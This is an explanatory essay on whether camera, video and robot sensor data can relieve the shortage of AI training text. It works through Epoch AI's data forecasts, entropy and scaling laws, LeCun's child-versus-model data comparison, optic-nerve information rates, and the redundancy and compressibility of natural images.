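# How Much Learnable Information Video and Robot Sensor Data Hold for Training AI

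## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people have written and put online. The supply of that text is finite, and for years developers have more than doubled the amount they use annually. Cameras, robots and wearable devices can record far more data than people could ever type. Some researchers and forecasters conclude that AI systems that learn from these recordings will never run short of training data. Whether they are right depends on how much a model can learn from a recording, which is hard to judge from the file's size.

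### How much text there is

The worry about running out of text rests largely on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is the unit of data a model processes. In text, it is a word or part of one, averaging about 0.8 English words. In pictures and video, it is a patch of an image or clip.

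In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues start from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the raw stock is around 500 trillion tokens. Much of this is junk, and they judged that developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model. But training on the same text several times can still improve a model, so they multiplied what was left by up to five. For example, keeping a fifth of the raw stock and training on it three times gives about 300 trillion tokens.

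The largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a dataset reaches 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. The median forecast for the exhaustion date was 2028, with an 80% confidence interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a small model on more data than its size calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. This brings the forecast date forward to 2027 if they overshoot fivefold and to 2025 if they overshoot a hundredfold.

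Epoch AI had already revised its forecast once. In 2022 it expected developers to exhaust high-quality text by about 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because it assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text works at least as well, and that repeating data does little harm. The stock of usable text grew because developers learned to use more of the text that already existed, and the same could happen with video.

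Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, roughly kept the earlier forecast's date but changed its conclusion. The largest training runs could still use all public human text before 2030, but data as a whole would not run out, because models can generate some of their own training material and because images, video and sound might enlarge the stock tenfold or more. The tenfold figure assumes that training on images, video and sound improves valuable abilities about as much as training on text does. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the institute's work, included no newer estimate of the text stock as of late November 2026. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026) in *How to Train Your Robot*, so they have not yet used the whole stock.

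### Why cameras and robots look like a way out

An embodied sensor stream is what a body in the world records over time: video, sound, touch, joint positions, forces and, for a robot, its own commands. The body may be a person with a camera on their head or a robot arm on a bench. In teleoperation, a common way of collecting robot data, a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's state. A model then learns from the recording to predict the robot's next action, such as a set of joint angles.

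The argument for abundance is that a camera records for as long as it has power, while somebody has to write every page of text. *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data*, a post on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, gives the amount of data as the number of sensors times the time elapsed. FineWeb, a public dataset of English web text, holds 15 trillion tokens. By the post's count, a single camera produces that many in 15.6 years, so a million cameras would need about eight minutes.

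Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, write that good text is running out while the visual world offers an "endless stream of signal". Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want AI agents to learn from their own experience because what human data can teach is "rapidly approaching a limit" in fields such as mathematics and coding. Other researchers compare the text used to train a language model with everything a four-year-old has seen. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that robot companies hope for a feedback loop in which robots produce new training data while doing useful work.

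There are reasons for caution. Potter points out that no public stock of robot recordings is comparable to web text. Videos of people are plentiful, but Lorica notes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026) that developers need a lot of machinery to turn them into something a robot can use.

The token count also depends on how the video is encoded. Fifteen trillion tokens in 15.6 years is about 30,000 tokens per second of footage. When Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, it assumed 22 tokens per second of video, because some encoders can represent an image in very few tokens. At that rate, the same camera filming the same scene would need more than 21,000 years to match FineWeb. The roughly 10 trillion seconds of video online would come to 220 trillion tokens, fewer than the internet's text. After including images and sound and varying every assumption,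 Epoch estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion usable tokens would be available by 2030, and called data the most uncertain of the four bottlenecks it studied.

### Bytes, unpredictability and learnable structure

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: how many bytes a stream contains, how many bits of it an observer could not have predicted, and how much of it teaches a model something it can reuse on other data. The answers differ by orders of magnitude even for coin flips.

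Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A bit is the amount of information in the outcome of one fair flip. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Heads on this coin is worth 0.15 bits and tails 3.32. The average, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs, is the entropy:

H = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per flip

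With natural logarithms, the same quantity is measured in nats (0.33 here), and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that entropy also sets a lower limit on storage, because no code can communicate the flips in fewer bits on average. A million flips stored at one bit each take up 125,000 bytes, or a million bits, but an ideal compressor needs only about 469,000 bits. The other 531,000 are redundant because a reader who knows the coin's probabilities can recover the flips without them.

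Mutual information measures how much one thing tells about another. Suppose a second coin is sticky, so that each flip repeats the previous result nine times in ten. In the long run heads and tails come up equally often, and anyone who looks at a single flip in isolation faces a full bit of uncertainty. Anyone who saw the flip before it faces only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between neighbouring flips. In symbols,

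I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains for someone who knows X. Consecutive frames of a video resemble flips of the sticky coin, since most of what one frame shows was already in the last.

Someone who watches either coin flip a million times learns one number, the nine-in-ten probability, to about three decimal places. Writing that number down takes around ten bits. So the record holds a million bits, of which 469,000 were unpredictable, and the watcher learns about ten bits from it that will help predict the next million flips.

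Real data have more to teach a model than coin flips do, but high entropy is still no sign that data have much to teach. A page of 3,000 random digits has an entropy of nearly 10,000 bits, because each digit carries log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits. A page of English prose of the same length has only about 3,000 bits, because English is much easier to predict. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their guesses that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. Yet a model that trains on the random digits can learn only that all ten are equally common, while a model that trains on prose can learn spelling, grammar and facts about the world, which it can use on pages it has never seen.

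Finzi and colleagues use the term epiplexity for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with images. A plain colour gradient gives a model little to learn because it is simple and almost wholly predictable. An animal photograph with its pixels shuffled has high entropy, but a model gets no reusable features from it. The original photograph is worth training on because it contains structure that a model can learn.

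### Loss, and what more data buys

Developers follow a model's learning through its loss, which is its average prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the actual token arrives, the model's error is log(1/p), the same quantity as for the coin. Tong and colleagues write the sum over a passage of n tokens as

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and dividing by n gives the loss per token. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit, per token.

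The average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the data. If a coin lands on one side nine times in ten, even a perfect model of it has an average loss of 0.47 bits per flip. A model that wrongly treats the coin as fair has a loss of 1 bit per flip, and training can remove only the 0.53-bit difference.

As models and datasets grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one for language models in 2022. In a common notation it reads:

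L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers choose the constants N₀, D₀, α, β and E to match the results of many training runs. The term with N is the penalty for a model too small to hold all the patterns in its data, and it equals one unit of loss when N = N₀. The term with D is the penalty for training on too few examples. Both penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow. Hoffmann's value for β was 0.28, so ten times as much data still leaves a little over half of the data penalty.

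E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data. It corresponds to the coin's 0.47 bits, because it measures how unpredictable the next token is even given everything before it. In Hoffmann's fit, E is about 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, per token of text. This value is extrapolated from finite runs and has never been observed directly. If the formula holds, more data and compute can reduce only the other two terms.

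The formula also makes precise what it means to run out of data. If D stops growing, a bigger model can shrink only its own term, and the loss levels off at E plus the remaining data penalty. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still gain about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would normally bring before the improvement levels off. A developer at that point has reached a data limit, where the lack of new, useful data holds back progress and more compute no longer helps.

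Using a camera's output as D makes the last term nearly vanish only under several assumptions. The formula treats every token as a fresh sample, but an hour of footage of a parked car can add as many tokens as an hour in a busy kitchen, with much less new information. E may also make up much more of the loss for raw video than for text, because every camera adds electrical noise to its pixels that no model can predict. E is also harder to measure for images than for text. Tong and colleagues score their model's text predictions by probability but its image predictions by squared error, which does not convert directly into bits.

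L measures how well a model predicts more data of the kind it was trained on. The formula does not include transfer, which means better performance on one kind of task because of training on another kind of data. Training on footage from a million doorbell cameras could bring L close to E for that kind of footage without making the model any better at folding a shirt.

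## Counting the bytes that eyes and cameras deliver

The best-known argument that the senses supply more data than text compares a language model with a small child. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. By his count, a four-year-old had taken in 50 times more data than a large language model. In 2025 he repeated the calculation and found the two roughly equal. Most of the difference comes from one number in the calculation.

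### A four-year-old against a language model

LeCun assumed that a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. That makes 20 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He then assumed that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, and that its two optic nerves, the cables between the eyes and the brain, contain two million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, the child's total is

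16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 1,150 terabytes. This is 58 times the text, which LeCun rounded to 50. On these numbers the child overtakes the model after about 300 waking hours, within weeks of birth.

In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), a lecture at New York University, LeCun cut the rate to 1 byte per second per fibre, which lowered the child's total to 115 terabytes. He also raised the amount of text to 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 90 terabytes. Together, these changes reduced the ratio of the child's data to the text from 58 to about 1.3. He used the same figures in *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University. At a conference in Paris, he said the two amounts were about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He still concludes on his slides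 that the child "has seen more data than an LLM", but the margin is now smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

### What the optic nerve carries

Experiments provide a check on the rate per fibre, though the most useful one used guinea pigs. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from ganglion cells, the cells in the retina whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. They showed the retina short films of natural scenes, with motion like that seen by an animal looking around, and played each film 60 to 100 times. Differences in a cell's firing between showings of the same film could not be information about the film, so they subtracted them as noise. The remaining information was about a quarter of the maximum the cell could have sent at its firing rate.

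Each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on its type. For the roughly 100,000 fibres in a guinea pig's optic nerve, that adds up to 875,000 bits per second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send nearly 9 million bits per second, a rate Koch and colleagues compared to that of an Ethernet connection.

That is a little over 1 byte per second per fibre, almost exactly LeCun's later assumption. His earlier assumption of 10 bytes (80 bits) is close to the upper limit that Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A strong stimulus can make a fibre fire about 50 electrical pulses per second, each carrying about 2 bits. This gives 100 bits per second per fibre, or at most 100 megabits per second for the whole nerve. But the cell types responding to Koch's films of natural scenes averaged only 3 to 8 pulses per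 second, so LeCun's lower figure is better for ordinary seeing.

Even the lower figure is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated every fibre as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene and so carry some of the same information. They also measured guinea pig cells rather than human ones, so their human estimate assumes that our fibres are about as active as a guinea pig's.

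### From gigabits to ten bits per second

Other estimates of human data intake differ from this one by factors of thousands or millions, mostly because they measure the data at a different stage on its way from the eye to the hand.

Counting data at the receptors gives the largest numbers. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, multiplies 130 million light-sensitive cells by ten signals per second and adds the other senses, for a total of 159 petabytes (159,000 terabytes) by the age of 30. A commenter replied that estimates for the optic nerve run from 1 to 10 megabits per second. Using the nerve's rate instead cut the post's figure for vision roughly 200-fold, to about 0.8 petabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate a similar rate at the receptors more carefully. A single cone, the type of cell used for daylight and colour vision, can transmit about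 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits per second. The retina's circuits then compress this at least tenfold before it leaves the eye.

The amount of visual information drops further inside the brain. According to *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, about a million bits per second leave the retina, only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive, and 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness. The review's figure for the retina's output is well below the estimate scaled up from Koch's guinea pig data, so all these numbers are rough.

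Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of human behaviour as the number of bits per second a person needs to pick one action out of all those available. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes per second, which comes to 10 bits per second at Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. A champion who memorises the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds takes in 18 bits per second. Across a dozen activities, from video games to reading, the estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

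The figure for behaviour is so low because it leaves out most of what the body does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The choice of face counts, but the finger placement, grip and small corrections by touch do not, because they all serve that choice. Zheng and Meister likewise class how hard a typist strikes each key as noise, though a robot learning to type would have to learn how hard to press. Ten bits per second is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast people make decisions, but a poor estimate of how much a machine could learn from watching or recording them.

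The table applies four of these rates to LeCun's 16,000 waking hours. For comparison, the text in his later version comes to 90 terabytes.

| Where the count is taken | Rate, both eyes or whole person | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cones (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 gigabits per second | 23,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves at their ceiling (Zheng and Meister) | 200 megabits per second | 1,440 terabytes |
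| Optic nerves during natural scenes (scaled up from Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 megabits per second | 126 terabytes |
| Choices between actions (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits per second | 72 megabytes |

Another figure often cited in these discussions, 474 kilobits per second for all the senses together, is a calculated break-even point rather than a measurement. It comes from the AI researcher James Betker's post *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, which examines the common claim that a three-year-old learns from far less data than a language model. Meta's Llama 65B trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which Betker counted as 16 bits each, for a total of 22.4 trillion bits. A three-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has lived through about 47 million waking seconds, so the child would have to take in 474 kilobits per second to match that total.

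The eyes alone supply 37 times that, according to the optic nerve estimate. But models have grown since. For the 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's later lectures, the same calculation gives a break-even rate of about 10 megabits per second, which the eyes exceed by less than a factor of two.

### What a camera records and what a model reads

A camera's data rate also depends on where it is measured. A high-definition camera recording 30 frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels per second captures 62 million pixels per second. At 3 bytes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, that is 187 megabytes, or 1.5 gigabits, per second, close to the capacity of the cones in one eye. At this rate, the camera would produce as much data as LeCun's 90 terabytes of text in under six days.

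Hardly anyone stores video uncompressed. Compression lets a viewer watch much the same film with less than a hundredth of the data. A high-quality YouTube stream runs at about 8 megabits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. At that rate, the camera would take nearly three years to produce as many bytes as the text.

Before a model reads video, a program called a tokenizer turns it into tokens, and the tokenizer's design determines how many. *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data* claims that 33 seconds of video yield a million tokens, based on a tokenizer made by the chip company NVIDIA. This tokenizer cuts each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and merges eight consecutive frames, so one token covers 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 pixels. Sixty-two million pixels per second then become 30,375 tokens per second. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, the same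 footage would yield 121,500 tokens per second.

NVIDIA's training data suggest a rate of that size. The company trained its Cosmos models, which generate video for robotics and self-driving cars, on 9,000 trillion tokens, including tokens from 20 million hours of recordings. If all the tokens came from those recordings, each second of recording supplied 125,000 tokens. A model that processed one frame per second, using 256 tokens per frame, would receive 256 tokens per second, and Epoch AI assumed only 22 per second in its forecast. The highest of these rates is more than 5,000 times the lowest.

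Counting tokens instead of bytes in the optic nerve can reverse LeCun's conclusion that the child has taken in more data than the language model. Suppose a high-definition camera had filmed everything the child saw in its 16,000 waking hours. At 30,375 tokens per second, the footage would come to 1.7 trillion tokens, about a seventeenth of the language model's 30 trillion. At 125,000 tokens per second it would come to about a quarter, and at Epoch's 22 tokens per second, one part in 24,000. The Hugging Face post warns that a text token and a video token are not equivalent, but its comparison with FineWeb still depends on treating them as the same unit.

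### The best case for counting bytes

LeCun's argument does not depend on the factor of 50. Even if a child's eyes delivered only about as much data as a large model's training text, the dataset on which children become competent would not be tiny. Betker made the same point about a smaller model.

A fairer comparison might even favour the child. LeCun counts text as stored on a disk, including its redundancy, while Koch's figure for the nerve excludes noise. At one bit per letter, 90 terabytes of text would shrink to about 11, which would put the child ahead by roughly ten to one. But the child's data would shrink too, because neighbouring fibres carry overlapping signals and most of what the eye sees was there a moment ago.

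LeCun also argues that text leaves out much of what people know. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and gives the example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. Language only approximately describes what people perceive. People can imagine what a water bottle will look like after a quarter turn without using words.

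LeCun concedes that video is more redundant than text but treats this as an advantage. In a written version of the argument, which Le (2025) copied into *Model Distillation*, he says that redundancy is "precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well". In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, without human labels. This can work only if the parts are related, as the sticky coin's flips are. A film of a falling bottle is redundant because gravity makes the bottle's motion predictable, and a model that learns to fill in missing frames has to learn something about how things fall.

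Betker adds that repetition helps a learner tell what matters from what does not. His evidence is that models improve when they train on the same data several times with small changes.

This is all correct, but a byte count still does not measure how much can be learned. The sticky coin's flips are also highly redundant, yet a million of them contain only about ten bits to learn. Video of a wall is even more redundant, and there is even less to learn from it.

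### Why bytes are not lessons

Fridman raised the main objection when he interviewed LeCun. He said that language is already very compressed and may contain enough accumulated knowledge for a model to infer how the world behaves. The sentence "dropped things fall" takes 19 bytes. In one second of watching something drop, a child's optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes, most of them about the floor, the wall and the light. LeCun answered that intelligence needs some grounding in an environment, real or simulated, and that any environment is much richer than what language can express. That may well be true, but it concerns what text omits, and Fridman had asked how much each byte is worth.

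In his own research, LeCun argues that models should not try to predict video pixel by pixel, because some details, such as the texture of a carpet the camera has not yet reached, are unpredictable. He recommends systems that predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore those details. If he is right, a good model should discard much of the 115 terabytes.

Zheng and Meister take the objection much further. They estimate that even someone who absorbed information at the pace of a memory champion, day and night for a hundred years, would end up with less than 4 gigabytes. They argue that unconscious learning from everything else that reaches the eye adds little, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself, but it only had to register that lines came in a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180,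 which takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. In their view, the other statistics of natural images, such as the mix of colours or of coarse and fine detail, can also be described in a few bits each.

This goes too far, because colour mixes and line angles are the simplest regularities in a scene and look much the same in every part of it. It takes far more than a few bits to describe what a cup looks like from behind, or how cloth folds when someone lifts a corner, and children learn such things largely without trying to memorise them. Zheng and Meister accept that learning of this kind could bypass the 10-bit limit, but they say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how. Their argument does show that a learner can retain very little from a huge stream of input, so the size of the input is not enough to determine how much the learner retains.

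Children who are blind from birth provide a more direct test. They learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data in LeCun's sum. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who learned to use the word "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. By Betker's generous count, vision supplies 26 gigabits at every glance, compared with about 4 megabits for touch and 160 kilobits for hearing. A blind child would then be missing more than 99.9% of the data, but the loss of understanding is nowhere near that large.

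LeCun's response is that "for blind children, it's touch", as IBM reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. This is a fair defence of the idea that a mind needs some contact with the physical world, since blind children handle objects, move around and find out what happens when they push things. But it doesn't support the argument from byte counts, because if children can learn most of the same things through a sense that carries thousands of times less data, the amount of data cannot be what matters most.

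Machines have also passed the child's total viewing time. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2, his team's video model at Meta, trained on a million hours, equal to the waking time of more than 60 four-year-olds. Yet in the Brown lecture where he gave that figure, he said that robots come nowhere near the intelligence of a house cat. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he told the Paris conference that data is not the constraint. He blames the way that most models learn. A child also chooses where to look and what to touch, while few of those million hours came with any record of what the person behind the camera was doing.

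## How much of a natural scene is redundant

A person who sees half of a photograph can guess much of the other half, so the data from eyes and cameras holds far less information than its size suggests. The best current models could compress a small colour photograph to about a third of its raw size without changing any pixels. Video services compress video to less than a hundredth of its raw size by allowing changes that viewers don't mind. Most of the difference between these two figures is camera noise and the exact pattern of fine textures, which a model gains little from memorising.

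### What makes a scene predictable

Most pixels lie within a single region, such as a wall, a sleeve or a patch of sky, and their neighbours usually show the same thing at nearly the same brightness. Larkin (2016), in *Reflections on Shannon Information*, explains that lossless image formats such as PNG use this similarity to predict each pixel from the ones above it and to its left. They then store only the error, which is usually small and takes few bits.

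Vision scientists describe the same regularity in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a given width. A sky that gradually darkens towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the blades of grass in a lawn have a high one. In natural images, the power at each frequency (the squared contrast) falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, so a pattern twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. In pure random noise, every frequency has the same power, and no pixel helps predict another.

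Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek measured this in 1994 on photographs of woodland in New Jersey and found an exponent of about 1.8 instead of exactly 2. When they lowered the resolution of the photographs by merging neighbouring pixels, the distribution of contrasts kept its shape. Edges and textures recur at every scale because objects come in all sizes and stand at all distances, so a twig near the lens can cover as many pixels as a tree trunk far away.

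The statistics of natural images are not exactly the same at every scale. Theis, Hosseini and Bethge (2012), in *Mixtures of Conditional Gaussian Scale Mixtures Applied to Multiscale Image Representations*, found that neighbouring pixels predicted each other less well after the pictures were shrunk. Pixels are therefore more predictable at higher resolution, so doubling a camera's resolution in both directions quadruples the raw bytes but less than quadruples the information.

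The power spectrum doesn't capture edges. When Theis and co-authors kept the power at every frequency but randomised how the patterns lined up, the pictures turned into featureless clouds. In real images, outlines continue from one part to the next, and strong contrast in one place makes strong contrast nearby more likely. Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2015) showed in *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* that simple linear methods remove some of the dependence between features that are very close together but none of it between features farther apart. A compressor needs a more flexible model to exploit the remaining dependence.

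Video adds redundancy over time. At 30 frames per second, a person walking past at 1.5 metres per second moves only 5 centimetres between frames, and the wall behind them does not move. In 1995, Dawei Dong and Joseph Atick measured the correlations in more than a thousand segments of motion pictures and found much less power in rapid flicker than in slow change. For fast changes in coarse patterns, power fell as the inverse square of the flicker rate. Fine patterns flickered faster than coarse ones because the details of a moving object cross a pixel more quickly than its overall shape does. Dong and Atick reproduced their measurements by assuming that objects at many distances move at many speeds.

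Salisbury and Palmer (2015), in *Optimal prediction and natural scene statistics in the retina*, filmed scenes including bees on a honeycomb, drifting lake ice and a tree in the wind. They point out that natural scenes have structure at every size and speed, so any single cut-off discards a lot of it. A developer therefore can't simply blur the video or drop most of its frames to remove the redundancy without losing much of that structure too.

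A simple model shows how little a camera records that is new if the world stands still. *On the Information Rates of the Plenoptic Function* imagines a camera moving along a wall. The 2007 paper divides the wall into strips, each with its own random content worth H(X) bits. At every time step the camera moves one strip forward or, with a smaller probability p, one strip back. The number of new bits per step is then at most

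H(p) + (1 − 2p) × H(X)

The term H(p) is the number of bits needed to record which way the camera moved, and the other term is the number needed to record new wall. Suppose each strip holds 1,000 bits and the camera steps back one time in ten. Recording the path takes 0.47 bits per step, as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and recording new wall takes an average of 800. If the camera sees 100 strips at once, each frame contains 100,000 bits, so on average more than 99% of a frame is redundant. A camera that is equally likely to step either way hardly ever reaches new wall, and its rate falls to at most one bit per step.

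### How many bits a picture holds

A useful estimate of a picture's entropy has to measure how well the rest of the picture predicts each pixel. Larkin notes that most textbooks instead count how often each grey level occurs and apply the formula from the coin example, which ignores where the pixels are. A smooth gradient and a screen of random noise can therefore get the same value. Researchers have measured how predictable pixels are in four main ways.

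In 1987, Daniel Kersten adapted for pictures the guessing game that Shannon had used on English text. Human observers saw a picture of 128 by 128 pixels with some pixels missing, and guessed the grey level of each missing pixel until they got it right. The number of guesses can be converted into bits because someone who guessed in exactly the same order could use it to reconstruct the picture. If they were told that the second guess was right for a pixel, for example, they could fill it in. If an observer needs one guess 70% of the time, two guesses 20% of the time and three 10% of the time, the record of guesses has an entropy of 1.16 bits per pixel.

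Kersten's pictures had 16 grey levels, or 4 bits per pixel. He found that 46% of this was redundant in a complicated picture of foliage and 74% in a picture of a face, which leaves about 2.2 and 1.0 bits per pixel. When few pixels were missing, a simple rule based on the nearest pixels guessed them as well as people did. Bethge, Wiecki and Wichmann (2007) ran a similar experiment and also found that pixels were highly redundant to human observers. But using only 16 grey levels removed most of the small fluctuations that an ordinary photograph records, so Kersten's estimates of bits per pixel are too low for a modern camera.

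In 2007, Damon Chandler and David Field searched for similar image patches instead of using observers. If only a thousand different patches existed, a collection of several thousand would nearly always contain an exact match for a new one. The more varied the patches are, the larger the collection must be to contain a close match. Chandler and Field measured how quickly the distance to the nearest match shrank as the collection grew, then extrapolated to estimate the patches' entropy. For patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the estimate for natural scenes was under half of that for random noise. Even when the noise was given the power spectrum of a natural scene, the scenes had under 60% of its entropy. Edges and other structure that the spectrum doesn't capture therefore account for a large part of the redundancy.

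This method's advantage is that it counts every kind of regularity, including those nobody has thought of. Its weakness is that it relies on extrapolation. At 3 bits per pixel, an 8-by-8 patch holds 192 bits, so an exact match would require a collection of about 2¹⁹² patches, whereas Chandler and Field had about a million. Greene and Trivedi (2023), in *Spatial Scene Memories Are Biased Towards a Fixed Amount of Semantic Information*, still considered a full estimate of the entropy of natural scenes infeasible because it would take too many images and too much computing.

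The next approach estimates redundancy directly. Hosseini, Sinz and Bethge (2010), in *Lower bounds on the redundancy of natural images*, measured the mutual information between a pixel and the pixels that come before it when a program reads the image row by row:

redundancy per pixel = H(pixel) − H(pixel | earlier neighbours)

The redundancy of a natural scene is the number of bits that a compressor saves on each pixel by using the neighbouring pixels. Researchers had usually estimated it by measuring the redundancy of whole patches and dividing by the number of pixels. Hosseini and his colleagues showed that their own estimate gets close to the true value with much smaller neighbourhoods.

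Theis and his co-authors compared several models on a standard collection of outdoor greyscale photographs. The estimated redundancy was 2.70 bits per pixel with a model that uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, 3.26 with an earlier model by Hosseini and colleagues, and 3.44 with the best new model. Redundancy here is the number of bits saved per pixel, so the number that remains depends on how many a pixel would need by itself. If the grey levels have an entropy of 7 bits, for example, a saving of 3.44 leaves 3.56 bits per pixel.

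Large neural networks now give the tightest estimates. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step. These models can also estimate how probable a picture is, and therefore how many bits it would take to store. In raw form, each of a pixel's three colour values takes 8 bits. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the models needed 3.01 bits per value at 32 by 32 pixels, 2.91 at 64 by 64 and 2.59 at 128 by 128. At the highest of these resolutions, that is 7.8 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in raw form. The number of bits per value falls as resolution rises, as the results for greyscale photographs would suggest.

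None of these numbers is the entropy itself. A model's loss equals the entropy of the data plus a penalty for every way in which the model's probabilities are wrong. Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024), in *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, write this as

H(Y) ≤ E[−log p(Y)]

where Y is the recorded image and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. The penalty is never negative, so the loss can only overstate the entropy, as it did for the model that took the biased coin for a fair one. Shen and his co-authors calculate an upper limit on their model's loss, so their figures may be a little further above the true entropy.

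Nobody knows how large the remaining gap is. A better model may find regularities that today's models miss, which can only lower estimates of entropy and raise estimates of redundancy. Compressed file sizes also depend on how well the compressor finds regularities. Larkin points out that rotating a picture by 90 degrees or mirroring it changes its compressed file size, although the amount of information stays the same.

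### From raw video to a compressed stream

The table shows how compression reduces the stream from the previous section's high-definition camera, which produces 62 million pixels per second. It assumes that each frame compresses as well as ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and that the camera is on a tripod filming a scene in which nothing moves. The lack of motion makes this the easiest possible case for saving data between frames.

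| How the stream is stored | Bits per pixel | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 24 | 1,493 |
| Lossless, each frame by itself | 7.8 | 483 |
| Lossless, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 6.3 | 393 |
| Lossy, each frame by itself | about 1 | about 62 |
| Lossy, using earlier frames | 0.13 | 8 |

Lossless compression has to reproduce every pixel exactly as the camera recorded it. A model like the one Shen and colleagues trained, compressing each frame separately, would reduce the stream to about a third of its original size. Ordinary formats such as PNG usually reduce it to closer to half.

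Even when nothing in the scene changes, earlier frames leave a substantial amount of the data unpredicted, because the recorded values still flicker. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 10,000 on average will typically be off by about 100, or 1%, and the camera's electronics add more noise. On a linear scale of 256 levels, an error of 1% at medium brightness is a little more than one level. Random errors with a standard deviation of one level have an entropy of 2.1 bits per colour value, or 6.3 bits per pixel. A lossless compressor has to store all of this noise, even if it can predict the scene perfectly.

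In this example, knowing the whole scene in advance shrinks the lossless stream by only about a fifth. A program that subtracted the previous frame would save nothing, because the difference between two frames contains the noise of both and takes about 2.6 bits per value. The noise figure assumes the camera measures all three colours at every pixel. Most cameras measure only one colour per pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so the true minimum could be as low as a third of that figure.

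Lossy compression can discard the noise. A typical program splits each frame into small blocks and represents each block as a sum of smooth and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the weak, fine patterns to zero and stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Ruderman (1994) reported that compression programs reduced disk space about tenfold. A good-quality photograph on the web now takes about 1 bit per pixel, and video with every frame stored at that rate would need 62 megabits per second.

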